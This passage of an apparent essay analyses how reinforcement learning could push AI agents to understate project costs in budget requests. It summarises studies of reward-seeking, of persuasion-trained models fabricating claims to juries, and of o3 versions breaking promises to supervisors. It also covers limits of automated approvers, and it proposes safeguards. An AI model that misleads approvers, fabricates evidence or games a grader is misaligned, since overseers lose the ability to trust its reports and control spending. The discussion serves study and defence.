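An AI unit's training might lead it to produce misleading estimates even if it had no wish to hoard money. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score depended on whether an approver said yes, training would favour whatever successful requests had in common, which could easily include low estimates.

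Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how a trait can spread in this way even when the score ignores it. Let s be 1 for an output with the trait and 0 for one without it, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies an output's probability. Then

change in the trait's share = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance is positive when outputs with the trait gain more probability than the rest. Biologists use the same formula, the Price equation, to describe natural selection.

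Suppose that 10 per cent of an AI unit's requests understate the cost to complete. The approver grants 90 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the accurate ones, or 63 per cent overall. If training changes the probability of each kind of request in proportion to its success rate, ω in the first round is 90/63 for low estimates and 60/63 for accurate ones. The share of low estimates rises from 10 to 14 per cent after one round, 46 per cent after five and 86 per cent after ten. Real training doesn't follow such neat proportions, but the calculation doesn't require any intention to deceive, as long as some estimates are low to begin with, and Bai and colleagues found many that were.

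Soubki and colleagues observed something similar in a very small model trained on arithmetic questions. Each question came with an answer that another person had supposedly suggested, and the score depended only on whether the model answered correctly. When the suggestions in training had been right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that is closer to a budget request. One model played the prosecutor and another the juror in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The prosecutor's score depended almost entirely on how much it raised the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. With a stubborn juror, who started at a 10 per cent chance of convicting, the prosecutor invented about one claim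 per case before training and more than six afterwards.

The prosecutor did not always recognise the claims it had made up. Wei and colleagues later asked it whether particular claims matched the evidence, and found that more training made it worse at spotting the false ones. Some of the fabrication was therefore error rather than deceit. An AI unit could likewise submit a low estimate by mistake and confirm it when asked.

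A strict approver may make the problem worse. The prosecutor used false information in 73 per cent of cases after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all cases after training against the stubborn one. If stricter approvers can be persuaded only by more misleading requests, an AI unit would learn to mislead when its approver is strict but nobody independently checks its claims. But Wei and colleagues trained fairly small models, and they used the same model to play the juror and to identify false claims. Logical argument was also associated with larger changes of belief, so fabrication was not the only tactic that worked.

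A model might also learn to do whatever it expects to score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on two different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders wanted tasks finished. The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

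| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

An AI unit with the late version's tendency might understate its costs or report them accurately, depending on which it expected to score better. The tendency may not be general, though. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it.

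Researchers are also studying why such tendencies spread. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Neither van der Weij's team nor Højmark's studied budget requests. The fourth condition therefore rests on a plausible mechanism and on experiments in other settings. There is no direct evidence that companies reward agents for getting money approved. A company could produce a similar effect without training anything, by keeping the agents whose proposals succeed and replacing the others.

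Rewarding the outcome as well as the approval could reverse the pressure towards low estimates. Suppose a request earns a reward only if it is approved and the project then finishes within the estimate. If 20 per cent of approved projects with low estimates do so, and 60 per cent of those with accurate estimates, then 18 per cent of all low requests and 36 per cent of all accurate ones earn the reward, and accurate requests spread instead. The unit might learn to pad its estimates, so the company would also have to compare them with what similar work had cost. In the Old Bailey cases, the best results came from combining guidance on acceptable arguments with penalties for misleading ones. Teaching the model to detect fabrication did not reliably help on its own.

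### How agents differ from human requesters

Speed makes agents harder to supervise. If the AI unit in the database example made a request every 15 minutes, it would reach the 20th in about five hours. A manager who read a weekly spending report would learn of the problem after the unit had finished. A human department that made one request a week would take more than four months to reach the 20th, which would give the same manager time to notice the problem.

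Software can also add up the requests as they arrive and hold the next one until somebody has reviewed the project. The total has to cover the whole project, because several agents in one unit could each stay below a per-agent limit. Holding a request often costs little, since idle agents aren't paid wages.

An automated approver can avoid approving requests out of habit and still fail to track total spending. In Anthropic's test, the auto mode check blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands, and that rate did not fall in longer sessions. But the check screens for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, so a harmless $5,000 batch of work could pass it 40 times. To judge whole projects, an AI approver would also need the running total.

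The approver may also lose less face by stopping an AI unit. Nobody loses a job when the agents stop, and the approver breaks no promise to a colleague. In Dorison and colleagues' experiments, people who abandoned a project were trusted less. That might not happen with an AI unit, although the experiments did not involve AI requesters. The approver may still have a reputation to protect, particularly if they persuaded the company to set up the unit.

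Cancellation fees and redundancy pay should usually be small too, so stopping is the right choice more often. That advantage disappears if the company has dismissed the people who used to do the work and can't operate without the unit. The unit's approver would then be in much the same position as Shoreham's regulators in 1984.
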